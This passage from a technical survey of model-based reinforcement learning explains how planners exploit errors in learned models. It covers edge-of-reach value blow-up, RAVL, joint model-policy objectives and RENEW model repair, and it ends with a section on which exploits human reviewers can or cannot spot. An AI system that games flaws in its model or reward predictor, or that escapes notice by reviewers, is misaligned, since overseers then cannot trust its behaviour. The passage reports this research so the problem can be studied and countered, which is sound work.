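The cause is the short rollouts used to limit compounding error. Suppose the recordings cover squares 1 to 5 of a corridor and each rollout lasts three steps. From square 5, the agent can reach square 8 only on the last step, so it never tries an action there and training never corrects that square's value. But training still uses that value to update square 7. If the network gives square 8 a value of 20 when the true value is 0, then with γ = 0.9 and no rewards along the way, the value of square 7 rises to 18, square 6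 to 16.2 and square 5 to 14.6. The policy learns to head for square 8. A network also tends to give neighbouring squares similar values, so raising the value of square 7 can raise that of square 8 again, and the estimates may grow without limit.

Sims and colleagues call such places edge-of-reach states. As with the impossible states in Dyna, the agent relies on values that it never trains, but edge-of-reach states are real and the model predicts them correctly. In a simple two-dimensional environment, the researchers solved the problem completely by supplying the true values for these states alone, which made up only 0.4 per cent of the states sampled.

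On D4RL, the agent's value estimates exploded when it trained in a learned model without a penalty. Exploited rewards could not explain this, because the model would have had to predict rewards of around 100 million, and the rewards the agent collected stayed below 10. Sims and colleagues conclude that penalties for model error had worked mostly by accident, because the model is also uncertain in the distant regions where edge-of-reach states tend to lie.

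RAVL applies pessimism to values instead of predictions. It trains an ensemble of N value networks and updates each one toward the lowest estimate of the next state:

Q_n(s, a) ← r + γ min_i Q_i(s′, π(s′)).

The networks disagree about states they weren't trained on, so the minimum of their estimates is low there. The method also worked on camera images with DreamerV2. Sims and colleagues note that learned models of the D4RL robots are already very accurate. An agent with a poorer model may need protection against both problems.

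### Training the model and the policy together

One way to reduce exploitation is to remove the objective mismatch between the model and the policy. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train both with one objective. The policy and the model together maximise the discounted sum of

(1 − γ) log r(s, a) + log [ p(s′ | s, a) / q(s′ | s, a) ] + constant,

where p is the environment's probability for the next state and q is the model's. The second term is negative when the model predicts an event more often than it really happens, so the policy gains less from false opportunities. Since p is unknown, a classifier estimates this ratio, as in the distribution correction described earlier. If it gives an imagined transition a 10 per cent chance of being real, the second term is log(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2.

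The best model under this objective is optimistic by design, giving high-return trajectories more probability than they really have. If two equally likely trajectories have returns of 1 and 3, it assigns the better one a probability of 0.75. The second term corrects for that optimism, and Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, with a perfect classifier, the objective never exceeds the logarithm of the real expected return. A practical algorithm loosely based on the theory matched earlier model-based methods and did better on some tasks where exploration is hard.

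*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) repairs the model where a planner is most likely to exploit it. The method uses an ensemble to find uncertain situations, generates pairs of rollouts from them and collects judgements of which rollout in each pair is more realistic. Training then makes the preferred rollout more likely under the model. The judgements have to be about realism because someone asked which rollout is better might, in a maze, choose one that reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall.

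With 1,600 comparisons, the share of correct predictions in 10 × 10 mazes rose from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent, compared with 93.2 per cent when the method chose situations at random. However, a program that knew the true dynamics, rather than people, made the comparisons. The study's measurements of prediction error and uncertainty also don't show how much less a planner would exploit the repaired model.

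### Which exploits could a person notice?

A planner can exploit a model that predicts observations by relying on events that never happen in the real environment, such as a fireball vanishing. Bhamidipaty and colleagues argue that people spot such gross violations at once, even without expertise in the task. But someone has to watch the rollouts the planner selects, since random ones may look fine. The planner also maximises predicted reward, so it can exploit a faulty reward predictor even when every predicted image looks right.

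When a model predicts rewards and values, the planner can exploit predictions that are too high. Jiang's faulty model, for example, predicted a large reward for pressing one button 20 times. Such a model produces no picture that a person could inspect for errors. MuZero's policy prior reduces the risk that the planner will exploit an error, but it doesn't reveal the error.

When a model predicts its own latent states, the planner can exploit it by choosing actions whose predicted final state is close to the encoded goal, even though taking those actions in the real environment would lead elsewhere. Decoding the predicted states into images may not reveal the error, because decoders are least reliable on unfamiliar latent states.

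For any of these targets, engineers can compare a plan's predicted return with its actual return. *Dream-MPC* (2026) makes this comparison for a planner that improves its actions by gradient ascent in a latent model. When the task was to swing up a two-link pendulum, the differences were small, probably because the planner planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. The agent has to act in the real environment before engineers can make the comparison, so it comes too late to prevent the first bad plan. If engineers have only fixed recordings, they can make the comparison only for plans that resemble something already tried.
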